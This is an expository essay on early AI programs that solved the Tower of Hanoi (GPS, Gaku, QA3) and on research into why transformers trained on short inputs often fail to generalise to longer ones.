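GPS had one method for simplifying a problem, which its designers called planning. The program left out some details, solved the simpler problem, and used that solution as an outline for the full one. In logic, it ignored the order of the symbols and the difference between "and" and "or". The plans did not always work. In the example from 1959, the first failed and the second succeeded. In the Tower of Hanoi, the equivalent would be to leave out the small disks, but a person would still have to tell the program to drop them. *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* describes a later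 program that generates simplified versions of the puzzle automatically. These versions exponentially reduce the number of positions in the search, but the time saved in practice depends on how much of the puzzle the program would otherwise have searched.

### The 1957 date

Marcus's commentary credits Simon with solving the Tower of Hanoi in 1957. The General Problem Solver (GPS) does date from that year. Newell, who describes it as joint work with Shaw and Simon, dates the first version to 1957. The *General Problem Solver* entry in HOPL, an online history of programming languages, lists a 1957 Carnegie working paper by all three that gives a preliminary description of the program.

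The evidence for the Tower of Hanoi is much later. An archive copy of the first general report, Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), is dated 30 December 1958. Newell, Shaw and Simon presented a paper with this title at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and *Computers and Automation* printed it the next month. The paper's worked examples come from logic and trigonometry. In 1961, Newell and Simon published a comparison of GPS with a student on a logic problem. By February 1963, the version of GPS in Newell's guide had complete information for two subjects, logic and a river-crossing puzzle called missionaries and cannibals. None of these accounts reports a run on the Tower of Hanoi.

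The earliest documented run of GPS on the puzzle is in Ernst and Newell's *GPS* (1969), a book about how general the program was. The book is a revision of a 1966 thesis, so the run may be a few years older. Ernst and Newell had also presented work on GPS at a computer conference, in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). A 1969 paper by Cordell Green reports that GPS, using Ernst's differences, solved the four-disk tower without ever considering a wrong position.

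An unpublished run before 1966 remains possible. Newell's 1963 list omits the Tower of Hanoi, but it also omits trigonometry, which has a worked example in the 1959 article, so the list does not rule out such a run. However, there is no documentary support for the claim that Simon solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. According to the documents, Newell, Shaw and Simon began GPS in 1957, and a later version had solved the puzzle by 1969, using differences that Ernst had chosen. The most likely explanation for the claim is that someone attached the program's date to one of its later results.

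### Hormann's Gaku and Green's QA3

Another program solved the puzzle before any documented run of GPS. Aiko Hormann, a researcher at the System Development Corporation in California, designed a learning program called Gaku, after a Japanese word for learning. *Programs for Machine Learning* (Hormann, 1962) uses the Tower of Hanoi as an example, but parts of the system were unfinished and Hormann worked through the example of learning by hand. *Designing an Artificial Student* (Hormann, 1964) reports runs on a Philco-2000 computer and mentions a detailed account from April 1964. The runs therefore took place between May 1962 and April 1964.

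Hormann gave Gaku a series of towers, starting with three disks. On that tower, the program relied heavily on trial and error, guided somewhat by routines that compared the positions of the disks. It then looked for a pattern in its successful moves. When Hormann moved it up to four disks, one part of the program split the problem into a three-disk problem and a one-disk problem, while another part tried to extend the pattern. The extended pattern was only partly right, so Gaku compared it with the solution it had just found and corrected it. It made fewer mistakes when it tried the new version on five disks, and eventually it arrived at a general pattern.

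In modern terms, Gaku was attempting length generalisation. Its first pattern fitted the three-disk tower but failed on four disks, which the program could detect only because Hormann gave it a taller tower. Gaku's version of the puzzle was also easier because the tower could finish on either of the two empty pegs. With that freedom, the iterative rule doesn't need to account for whether the number of disks is odd or even. Hormann's description of the tests mentions no tower taller than five disks.

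Green's *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* is mainly about QA3, a program at the Stanford Research Institute that solved problems by proving theorems. For the Tower of Hanoi, Green expresses the starting position and the legal moves as logical axioms, then has the program prove that a state exists in which all the disks are on the third peg. To prove this, QA3 has to construct such a state, and the construction contains the list of moves. Given 13 axioms for the three-disk puzzle, the program generated 98 logical statements and kept 25. Twelve of those 25 were not part of the proof and amounted to exploring five unnecessary positions.

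Several people wrote axioms for the puzzle, but many of these versions did not lead to a solution. Green expected four disks to be much harder than three and suggested solving the three-disk puzzle, saving the answer, and then asking for the four-disk solution. Green admitted that this "can be considered as cheating", since a person tells the machine which smaller problem to solve first, and pointed out that Ernst's differences guide GPS in a similar way. Green also noted that with an added induction axiom, the axioms would imply a recursive program for any number of disks, but QA3 had not yet run that version.

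People therefore made essential choices in both GPS and QA3. They noticed that the largest disk should come first, or that some descriptions of the puzzle work better than others, and wrote this into the programs' data. Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged that GPS would need to learn rules such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines" for itself, and described its ability to link differences with operators as only a start.

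### Classical programs and language models

The table compares the recursive program, GPS with Ernst's kind of differences, and a standard transformer that writes out the moves as text.

| | Recursive program | GPS | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the procedure is | In five lines of code | In the general methods, the differences and their order | In the weights, unless the user writes it into the prompt |
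| Where the state is | In a stack of unfinished calls | In a description of the board and a stack of goals | In the text so far |
| What one step does | Opens or closes a call, or moves a disk | Compares two positions, chooses a move or makes one | Sends the text through the layers and adds one token |
| What grows with n | The stack, by one call per disk, and the running time, which doubles | The stack, by three goals per disk, and the number of goals, which doubles | The text, which more than doubles, while the number of layers stays fixed |
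| Who supplied the procedure | A programmer | Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the methods, and Ernst chose the differences | Training adjusted the weights to fit examples |
| How it fails | It runs out of memory or time | It rejects the goals it needs, or runs out of memory or time | It writes a wrong move and continues from there |

GPS checks the conditions of every move before making it, so when it fails, for example because of a bad ranking of the disks, it normally stops in a legal position. A language model that writes out a list of moves has no such check built in, so an illegal move becomes part of its input like any other text.

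GPS takes as many steps as it needs to plan a move. Before its first move, it opens ten goals with three disks and 37 with twelve. A standard transformer can't take extra steps while producing a token, so for a tall tower it has to spread the planning over a chain of thought or use a rule that needs less planning, such as the binary rule.

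## Which procedures a transformer can carry out at every length

Even a rule that needs little planning has to work on towers taller than any in the network's training data. Let f be a function that gives the correct output for every input, such as the right next token after any partly written solution. A network trained on inputs of length up to L length-generalises up to M if it also matches f on all inputs of length between L and M. It length-generalises perfectly if it matches f at every length.

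This can fail in two ways. There may be no single setting of the weights that computes f at every length, or there may be one, but training on short inputs leads to a different setting that agrees with f only up to L. A procedure is representable if one setting of the weights carries it out correctly at every length, and learnable if training on short examples leads the network to that setting. Every learnable procedure is therefore representable, but a representable one may not be learnable. Representability requires one setting for all lengths because a large enough network could store the complete list of moves for any one tower.

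In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) define length generalisation exactly, using an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers every transformer with room for n tokens that matches the target function f on all inputs up to length n/2. It then picks one of the simplest, counting extra layers, larger weights and finer numerical precision as complexity. Length generalisation holds if, from some n onwards, the chosen transformer also matches f on all inputs up to length n.

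They prove that this happens exactly when one idealised transformer of fixed size computes f at every length, using position only in limited ways. It can look a fixed number of tokens back, or follow a repeating pattern such as every second token. The ideal learner sees every short input and fits all of them perfectly. Real training does neither, so a transformer can still fail in practice on a task that meets this condition.

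### Layers and attention

A transformer layer processes all positions at once, and each position can use only what the previous layer produced. If each attention step depends on the result of the one before, each step therefore needs its own layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it performs 96 rounds of attention before each new token, however long the text is.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, measured this limit with strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. The network had to recognise strings that start with a and have exactly k blocks of any length. For the type of transformer they study, they prove that d layers are enough for d + 2 blocks but not for d + 3. Networks they trained came close to this prediction. With two layers, accuracy was 100 percent on four blocks, 51 percent on five and 8 percent on six.

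Attention takes a weighted average over earlier positions. With equal weights, the average is the proportion of positions that have some property, so attention can in effect count them. It can also find earlier tokens that match the current one, or look back a fixed distance. It has much more trouble finding a token by its place in a long text, because the theory allows no rule such as "look back half the length of the text".

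### RASP and C-RASP

To study these abilities, researchers use small programming languages whose operations match what transformers can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the first, RASP, in 2021. C-RASP, or counting RASP, is a later variant by Yang and Chiang that works for inputs of any length. A C-RASP program computes a value at every position of the input, either a yes or no or a whole number. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, list its operations, which include these:

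| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Test the symbol at a position | Is this an opening bracket? |
| Combine yes-or-no values | Is this a bracket and not an opening one? |
| Count the positions so far that have a property | How many opening brackets so far? |
| Add or subtract counts | Opening brackets minus closing ones |
| Compare two counts | Are there more closing brackets than opening ones? |

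Huang and colleagues show that C-RASP can check whether brackets balance, as in "(())()". The program below does this.

```
opened  = number of "(" so far
closed  = number of ")" so far
bad     = closed > opened
errors  = number of bad positions so far
accept if, at the last position, opened = closed and errors = 0
```

The string "())(" has two opening brackets and two closing ones. But by the third position there are two closing brackets and only one opening one, so the program records an error and rejects the string. The program needs two rounds of counting, and the second uses the results of the first. The program doesn't depend on the length of the string, so checking brackets is representable.

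Copying an arbitrary string is outside the class. If a network has to copy 1,000 random binary digits, the second half of the text depends on 1,000 bits of information from the first. Huang and colleagues prove that the idealised transformer can pass on far less than this. Because it uses position only in limited ways, its attention sorts earlier tokens into a fixed number of groups and takes a total for each. A total over 1,000 tokens takes about ten bits. Doubling the string's length doubles the number of bits needed but adds only one bit to each total, so for a long enough string the totals cannot hold the information, however large the network is.

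Copying is easy if no symbol occurs twice, because the network can find the symbol it has just written in the original and write the next one. Repeated symbols make its place in the original ambiguous, which makes copying impossible. Adding two long numbers is impossible for the same reason, which helps to explain why networks do better on the addition tests described earlier when markers show which digit is which.

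Two simpler tasks that are relevant to the Tower of Hanoi are also outside C-RASP. One is deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's. The other, flip-flop, is finding which of two symbols occurred most recently when any amount of irrelevant text may follow. Counts show how many of each symbol there were, but not which came last. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides in reasonable time whether a task has a C-RASP program, for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. The algorithm rules out every task that requires counting events in a repeating cycle, such as odd, even, odd, or 0, 1, 2, 0.

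These limits apply to transformers of fixed size and precision that answer in one pass. For any given length, there are weights that let a transformer copy the input or compute its parity, but the network has to grow in some respect as the input gets longer.

### How long the training examples must be

For every task with a C-RASP program, Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some finite training length is enough, but it does not give that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general method can calculate it, even for programs with only two rounds of counting.

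The proof uses equations in whole numbers, such as x · y = z. For any system of these equations, it constructs a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the system. This program differs from one that rejects every string only on strings that encode a solution. If the smallest solution is very large, the two programs agree on all strings too short to encode it, and a learner trained only on those strings can't distinguish the programs.

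If someone could calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program, they could run the program on every string up to that length and find out whether the equations have a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all such equations, so the required length must grow faster than any computable function of program size. This is the worst case over all programs, and a particular procedure may need only short examples. But no general formula can give the number of disks a network must master before its success on every taller tower is certain.

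Izzo and colleagues do find bounds for certain transformers with one or two layers. Their proof replaces a long input with a short one on which the network behaves almost identically, such as one with nearly the same proportion of each symbol. Two networks that agree on all short inputs must therefore nearly agree on long ones. The two-layer result assumes that the network's outputs change smoothly. A C-RASP comparison like "more a's than b's" jumps from no to yes, which this assumption rules out, so the result does not conflict with the one for C-RASP.

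A computable bound on the training length needed also exists for transformers that round their numbers even inside attention. These transformers can count only up to some limit, so they cannot check brackets nested arbitrarily deep. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the training length they need can be exponential in the size of the network. For example, a network that uses p bits can detect whether a string has at least 2^p a's, and this ability cannot be observed on shorter strings.

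Henry and colleagues give an explicit threshold, C, for the same kind of network. If the trained network matches the target on every string up to length C, it matches on all strings. This works because each input symbol either leaves the network's internal state unchanged or moves it to a new state, and the network can never return to a state it has left. C is an upper limit on the number of these moves before any difference between the network and the target appears.

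Training on random strings of length exactly C is extremely inefficient, because few of them go through the whole chain of states. With an alphabet of two symbols and C = 20, by the paper's formula, strings of 20 symbols require about a million times as many examples as very long strings do, while strings of 40 symbols require less than twice as many.

### What written steps add

In a chain of thought, each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote, so a network with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 96,000 calculation steps in sequence.

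Parity shows how this helps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, describe a program that finds whether a binary string has an even or odd number of 1s by alternately writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even". It stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes four words and ends on "odd". At each step, the program only has to look at the previous word and compare two counts, and C-RASP can do both.

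Transformers that write out their steps in a chain of thought are Turing-complete, meaning that they can in principle carry out any algorithm. Earlier proofs of this used a simplified form of attention that picks out only the best-matching positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves it for standard attention. The transformer in the proof imitates a machine that has a few counters and can raise, lower and test them. It writes down each step the machine takes and works out the counters' values by counting the steps already written.

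Their construction guarantees length generalisation, but its basic form works only for problems where the order of the input symbols doesn't matter. That form cannot recognise palindromes, for example. Jiang and colleagues remove this limit by giving attention extra information about the distance between tokens.

Kraus and colleagues find a stricter limit for the usual ways of encoding position. If the vocabulary is fixed, the guarantee covers only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve by counting inputs and comparing the counts with thresholds. Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps is probably outside this class. So there may be weights that carry out a procedure, but no guarantee that training on short examples will find them.

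They trace the difficulty to two operations, finding the right place in earlier text and finding the most recent value written there. For the first, they label every place with its own token, called a signpost. For the second, they record each change with both the old value and the new one, as in "1 → 0", so the network can count changes instead of finding the latest entry. There must be a change away from 0 between any two changes to 0, so the current value is 0 exactly when changes to 0 outnumber changes away from it, counting the starting value as a change to that value.

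Kraus and colleagues prove that transformers with an unlimited supply of signposts can learn to imitate any algorithm at every length, under the same ideal conditions as before. The text grows only in proportion to the algorithm's running time. Real models have a limited vocabulary, but their context is also limited, so one signpost for each position in it would be enough.

### A worked analysis of the two rules

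The following analysis is inferred from these theorems but not proved. It assumes that the model writes each move in the Apple format, [disk, from peg, to peg].

| What the next move depends on | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| Iterative rule: whether it is disk 1's turn | In the previous move |
| Iterative rule: where disk 1 goes next | In disk 1's last move, two moves back |
| Iterative rule: where the larger disks are | In moves scattered through the whole text |
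| Binary rule: the number of the move | Nowhere in the text, unless the model counts the moves or writes the number down |

Under the iterative rule, disk 1 makes every other move, and these moves are easy to compute. When it is disk 1's turn, its last move was two moves back. If that move was [1, 2, 1], which took disk 1 from peg 2 to peg 1, the next is [1, 1, 0], because disk 1 continues to the third peg. The lookback is two moves for a tower of any size, so a transformer can compute disk 1's moves at every length. If the prompt gives n in digits, the last digit determines the first move, which depends only on whether n is odd or even.

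The other moves depend on the rest of the board, because the disk to move is the smallest one that is not on disk 1's peg. Finding it requires the positions of the larger disks, and disk k moves only once every 2^k moves. The latest move of disk 8 can be 256 moves back, and each extra disk doubles the longest distance. Looking up a disk's most recent move is the flip-flop task, which a transformer cannot represent at every length.

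A disk's position can be found by comparing counts, without searching the earlier moves. A disk is on a given peg if its arrivals there, counting its starting position as one, outnumber its departures. The notation already supplies what is needed, since each move gives the disk's number, its old peg and its new peg. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers can check plans of any length, even with more objects than in training, if every action changes everything it is supposed to change. A Hanoi move meets this condition because the disk always leaves one peg and arrives at another.

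Before move 6 of the three-disk solution, disk 1 has just moved to peg 0. Disk 2 has arrived on peg 1 once and never left, so it is still there. Because it is not on disk 1's peg, it is the disk to move. The remaining peg is peg 2, so the move is [2, 1, 2].

Sarrof and colleagues' theorem covers checking a plan but not writing one, which also requires finding the smallest disk that is not on disk 1's peg. In their version of C-RASP, a program can test whether two disk numbers are equal or a fixed distance apart, but it has no operation for finding the smallest number in a growing set. The model could instead write out the search, trying disk 2, then disk 3, and so on until it finds the right one. This takes fewer than two tries on average, whatever the height of the tower.

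Exact counting is harder for a real network than for a C-RASP program. Near the end of the twelve-disk solution, disk 2 has made about 1,000 moves, of which about 680 were to or from any given peg. The numbers of arrivals and departures at that peg differ by at most one. Because attention averages over these moves, a difference of one becomes about 0.0015, which the network has to distinguish from zero. The theory avoids this difficulty by not rounding the sums inside attention.

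For the binary rule, the model can get the move number m by counting the moves so far. It must also compute how many times 2 divides m, which means testing whether m is a multiple of 2, 4, 8 and so on. C-RASP cannot do this with counts alone. If every move takes the same number of tokens, a program can also use repeating patterns of position. However, each extra disk requires a pattern twice as long, and a program of fixed size contains a limited number of patterns. The binary rule therefore seems to be representable in a single pass per token only up to some fixed number of disks.

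A written counter removes this limit. The model keeps m in binary and records only the digits that change. When m goes from 3 to 4 (011 to 100 in binary), the two right-hand digits change from 1 to 0 and the third changes from 0 to 1. Exactly one digit changes from 0 to 1 at each step, and its place, counted from the right, is the number of the disk to move. In this example that is disk 3, the correct disk for the fourth move. To find the pegs, the model also needs the remainder of m after division by 3, which it can write down and update at each step.

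The counter adds fewer than two digit changes per move on average. But like the iterative rule, it relies on exact comparisons of counts, because the model has to work out each digit's current value from its past changes. The iterative rule can use the list of moves as its record, but the binary rule needs a second record, which the Apple format does not include.

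## Why training on short examples often teaches the wrong rule

A transformer may be able to represent a rule that works at every length and still not learn it from examples. Suppose someone trains a network on the solutions for one to six disks. To choose the first move, the network could work out whether the number of disks is odd or even, or it could use a table with six entries (peg 2 for one disk, peg 1 for two, and so on). Both methods give the correct first move for every training example, but the table has no entry for seven disks.

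For any length L, many rules agree on every input up to L and disagree on longer ones. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses and is not enough to choose between them. The network's design and training determine which rule it follows. A shortcut, such as the six-entry table, is a rule that fits all the training examples but fails on longer ones.

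A network of fixed size and precision can express only finitely many rules, so long enough examples would distinguish the right rule from the wrong ones. Henry and colleagues derived a sufficient length for such networks, but they also proved that any general bound of this kind must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of different values that the network's arithmetic allows. A common 16-bit number format allows tens of thousands of values, so the guarantee is of little use to anyone training on short examples.

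### Marcus's copying experiment

Marcus attributes the Apple result to a weakness he studied in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998). He trained a small feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, to copy ten binary digits. The network had ten hidden units, and each digit had its own input unit and output unit. It had no attention and did not read its input as a sequence of tokens.

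When Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 possible inputs, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it failed on odd ones, putting a 0 in the last place. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

*Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) gives a version with four digits. The training pairs are 1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110 and 0000 → 0000, and the test input is 1111. The people Marcus asked answered 1111, but the network generally gave 1110. Marcus points out that the network's answer is mathematically justified, because the last output digit was never 1 in training.

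The failure follows from the way training changes the weights. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. The last input unit was always 0, so its outgoing weights kept their random starting values. Training also adjusts the weights into each output unit independently of the other output units, so the tenth output unit learned nothing about copying from training on the other nine digits. Marcus calls this training independence.

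In another run, Marcus first trained the network to copy all the numbers, both odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It still could not reverse odd numbers.

Marcus applied the same argument to problems of growing size. One well-known network that predicted which way a balance beam would tip had separate input units for each peg. Marcus argued that such a network, if trained on beams 100 pegs wide, would fail on beams 104 pegs wide because the units for the extra pegs would be untrained.

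He said his argument was about what the network learns, not what it can represent, since some setting of its weights does copy every number. He also described a network that holds the whole number in one unit, with a single connection to the output. A weight of 1 on that connection copies any number, and the network needs very few examples because its design leaves it no other kind of rule to learn.

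Marcus's proof applies to only some of a transformer's weights, those that belong to a single position or a single token. The rest are used at every position, so what the model learns about a 1 in the third place can also apply in the tenth. Solutions for up to six disks never move disk 7, so training a network from random weights on only those solutions would push the probability of naming disk 7 towards zero, as it did with the 1 in Marcus's last place. The problem is less severe for a commercial language model, because its training data includes the number 7 in many other settings.

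### Positions never seen in training

A transformer needs some way to represent the order of its tokens. One common method adds a separate list of learned numbers to the token at each position. This reintroduces weights that belong to a single position.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, tested the consequences on a simple task in which a network sees a random sequence from a vocabulary of 20 tokens and has to output the token a fixed number of places before the end. They trained networks with one layer and one attention head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 48. With learned positions, accuracy was 100 percent within the training range and about 7 percent outside it, close to the 5 percent expected from guessing.

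No training sequence uses the numbers for position 20, so training never adjusts them to the task. On longer sequences, the network's attention stayed at a fixed place within the range of positions seen in training instead of following the end of the sequence. Three repairs made after training, including stretching the table of positions to cover the new length, left accuracy at chance.

The same network did far better with rotary position coding, the usual choice in today's large language models. It copied the second-to-last token with 83 percent accuracy at 48 tokens. Rotary coding rotates each token's numbers by an angle that grows with the token's position. When attention compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so "one token back" means the same thing at position 12 and at position 40.

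A network can also work without position coding, because each token attends only to earlier ones, which gives the network some information about order. Kazemnejad and colleagues found in 2023 that such networks generalized to longer inputs better than networks with the usual position codings. However, a longer input has positions the network did not see in training, and it may also require looking back over unfamiliar distances.

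Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, tested the effect of distance separately from that of text length. They kept the text at 256 tokens and varied the delay after which an eight-layer transformer had to copy ten tokens. The training delays were between 15 and 25 tokens. On delays outside this range, the network without position coding did best and the one with rotary coding did worst. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the gain was less than proportional to the number of delays added.

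Rotary coding carries a rule to new positions as long as the rule looks back the same distance, but does badly when that distance changes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the rule for disk 1 always looks back two moves, so it could carry over to taller towers. Looking up the larger disks is harder because the longest distance doubles with each extra disk.

Networks also use position where they should use content. For example, in all four training runs in *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text learned a mechanism that relied on matching positions, although the layer varied. Another example is the standard transformer in *Rational Transductors* (2026), which trained only on 40-token sequences and fell to chance accuracy, about 20 percent, on longer ones.

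A position code can also favour a particular rule by design. ALiBi, for example, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. In tests by Singh and colleagues, accuracy with ALiBi was about 97 percent when copying the token one place back, but only 11 to 13 percent when copying the token two places back, because ALiBi always favours the nearer token.

### Attention spread over more tokens

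Even when attention finds the right token, longer inputs weaken the signal. The attention weights at each step add up to 1, so every extra token takes a share. Suppose that the other tokens receive, on average, r times as much attention as the right one. With L tokens in all, the right token's share is

a(L) = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

This share shrinks as L grows, however small r is. Singh and colleagues fitted a formula of this form to their rotary networks. For the token one place back, they found r = 0.022, with 0.82 in place of the first 1 in the denominator. By this fit, the right token gets about 87 percent of the attention at 16 tokens and 54 percent at 48. That is usually still enough for a correct output, which is why accuracy fell only to 83 percent.

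The effect arises because attention divides a fixed total among the tokens, so it occurs however the network encodes position. Training could offset it by making the right token's score much higher than the rest. But a modest lead is enough to give the right answer on short inputs, so training on them creates little pressure to learn a larger one.

### Two ways to sort

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found that the same network can learn either a rule that extends to longer inputs or one that doesn't, depending on its random starting weights. They trained small transformers to read 16 different whole numbers in random order and write them out from smallest to largest. Each had two layers with one attention head per layer, although one layer is enough for the task. The researchers left out position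 coding, which rules out failures caused by unseen positions.

The trained networks sorted lists of 16 numbers perfectly. When the researchers switched off the second attention layer in each network, accuracy either stayed at 100 percent or dropped to about zero. They call the networks that did not need the second layer single-stage and the others two-stage. The table compares the two kinds, mostly for networks that sort numbers from 1 to 256.

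| | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 16 random numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Same, with the second attention layer off | 100% | about 0% |
| Numbers that get more than 4% of the first layer's attention, 16 in the list | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Same, 128 in the list | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Lists of up to 256 numbers | fails | nearly perfect |

After writing a number, the network has to find the next larger one in the list. In a single-stage network, attention falls on several larger numbers at once, and later parts of the network seem to pick the right one. This works when the numbers are far apart. If K numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and about 2 for a list of 128, and every gap is 1 for a list of 256.

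Single-stage networks can't reliably sort runs of consecutive numbers, even short ones. They had this flaw from the start, but the usual accuracy test did not reveal it because random lists of 16 almost never contain such runs. As lists get longer, small gaps between numbers become common and the errors appear.

In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. At medium gaps, the first layer appears to give the second an upper limit for the next number, so the second only has to search between the current number and that limit. To test this, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to different numbers. The second layer's focus shifted accordingly and usually stayed below the chosen number. Narrowing the search also counteracts the spreading of attention.

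The starting weights alone determined which solution the networks learned. When both layers started with random weights of the same scale (0.01), 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all of them two-stage, and with the first layer's scale raised to 0.012, none were. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest this happens because the layer with larger weights develops first. If the first layer solves the task before the second develops, the second is never needed.

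The simpler solution was the more general one when the researchers trained the same design to find the smallest number in a list. Two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in a list of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096 but more common in long lists. Single-stage networks handled these cases better, so they worked on longer lists. In both tasks, networks failed on long lists because the inputs they handled badly became more frequent.

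Training on longer lists helped with some inputs and hurt with others. Even the single-stage networks sorted consecutive runs perfectly when trained on lists of 64 numbers. But the largest gap the networks could handle shrank as the training lists got longer, because large gaps became rarer.

The failure of single-stage sorting also disappeared when Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads. Every network they trained to sort with this design could handle long lists, including networks with a single layer. Large language models have many heads per layer, so they may not have this flaw. The researchers leave open whether starting weights determine which of several competing solutions a large model learns from ordinary text. But their result shows that perfect accuracy at the training length isn't enough to identify the rule a network has learned, even when the data and the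 design are fixed.

### Regularisation and training time

Since several rules fit the training data equally well, changes to the training procedure can affect which one a network learns. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) studied regularisation, which covers techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Two such techniques are weight decay, which constantly shrinks the network's weights during training, and dropout, which sets a random share of its internal values to zero.

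In one experiment, transformers with 400 million weights trained on texts of 2,000 tokens and were tested on texts of 4,000 to 8,000. Their performance on the longer texts improved at first, then got worse as they overfitted to the length of their training texts. With weight decay, the decline began after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, and the peak was 55 percent higher.

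Dropout improved performance on longer texts, and it worked much better when Vasylenko and colleagues applied it after the step that rescales the network's internal values. The usual order, with dropout before rescaling, makes those values systematically different in training and in use. The researchers then modified SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights and a training length of 4,000 tokens, so that attention in most layers looked back only 4,000 tokens, and trained it further at the same length. The table gives scores out of 100 for finding one fact in a long text and for RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks.

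| | One fact, 4,000 tokens | One fact, 8,000 | One fact, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Further training with weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Dropout in the usual place | 100 | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after the rescaling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |

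Finding one fact in a text 64 times the training length is impressive, but the broader score fell by two thirds at eight times the length. The gain also came with a drop of about nine points on RULER at the original length. Most of these tests involve finding information rather than carrying out a long procedure. In 2024, another group found that dropout badly hurt the ability of transformers to add longer numbers. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to where the dropout was placed, but do not report repeating the addition test with dropout in the new place.

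### Reusing the same layers

A looped transformer reuses the same layers for earlier and later steps, so it can do more calculation on a longer problem without needing more weights.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested two existing network designs on tasks that apply one step after another. In one task, the network gets a starting item and a list of relations, and must follow the relations from item to item and report the final item. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 12 tokens. One design keeps the current item in a fixed place and updates it on each pass. On inputs of 20 tokens, it got the fourteenth step right 94 percent of the time, but on inputs of 30 tokens, its average accuracy over steps 12 to 19 was 5.5 percent.

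The researchers then ran the network on the first 20 tokens of the same problem and copied its internal record of the current item into the longer run. Accuracy on the same steps rose to 83.6 percent, so the network could still carry out the step, but its record of the intermediate result had deteriorated. Neither design reliably recovered from a mistake, so errors carried over into later steps.

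Success on longer inputs did not always mean that a network had followed the intended steps. In another task, each step multiplies the current number by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed M. If M is 50 and the multiplier is 10, then 3 becomes 31, and 8 becomes 81, which also leaves 31. A network that has 8 instead of 3 at this point still gets the right final answer. Both designs did much better when M was not prime, which makes such merging possible, than when it was prime. In several of the successful cases, Liang and colleagues could not find most of the earlier intermediate values inside the network.

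The Tower of Hanoi offers no such escape when the model has to list every move, because each position has to be right.

### Written steps and gradual lengthening

Anil and colleagues reported in 2022 that making a language model larger did not by itself close the gap between its performance on short and long problems, but that getting it to write out intermediate steps helped. Later work has qualified the finding about intermediate steps. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite growing evidence that larger models and more examples often make little difference to length generalisation.

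Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a set of 23 million logical statements, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained some language models to write the proof before the verdict and others to give the verdict directly. The models trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and were tested on statements with longer proofs. Writing the proof generally helped on sets of many different statements with short proofs, but hurt on narrow sets with long proofs. On one such set, based on the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole, models with seven billion weights did up to 50 percentage points better when they answered directly.

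Models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong classifications, but on the harder sets they often failed to finish. Çakar and Tong suggest in a summary for the Kempner Institute that long written steps dilute the information needed for the answer. The comparison probably makes the models that answered directly look better than they are, because a yes-or-no question leaves room for lucky guesses and surface clues, while a list of 255 Hanoi moves does not. Still, like the pigeon problems, the Tower of Hanoi has very little variety, with one standard problem for each n, and a solution whose length grows exponentially with n.

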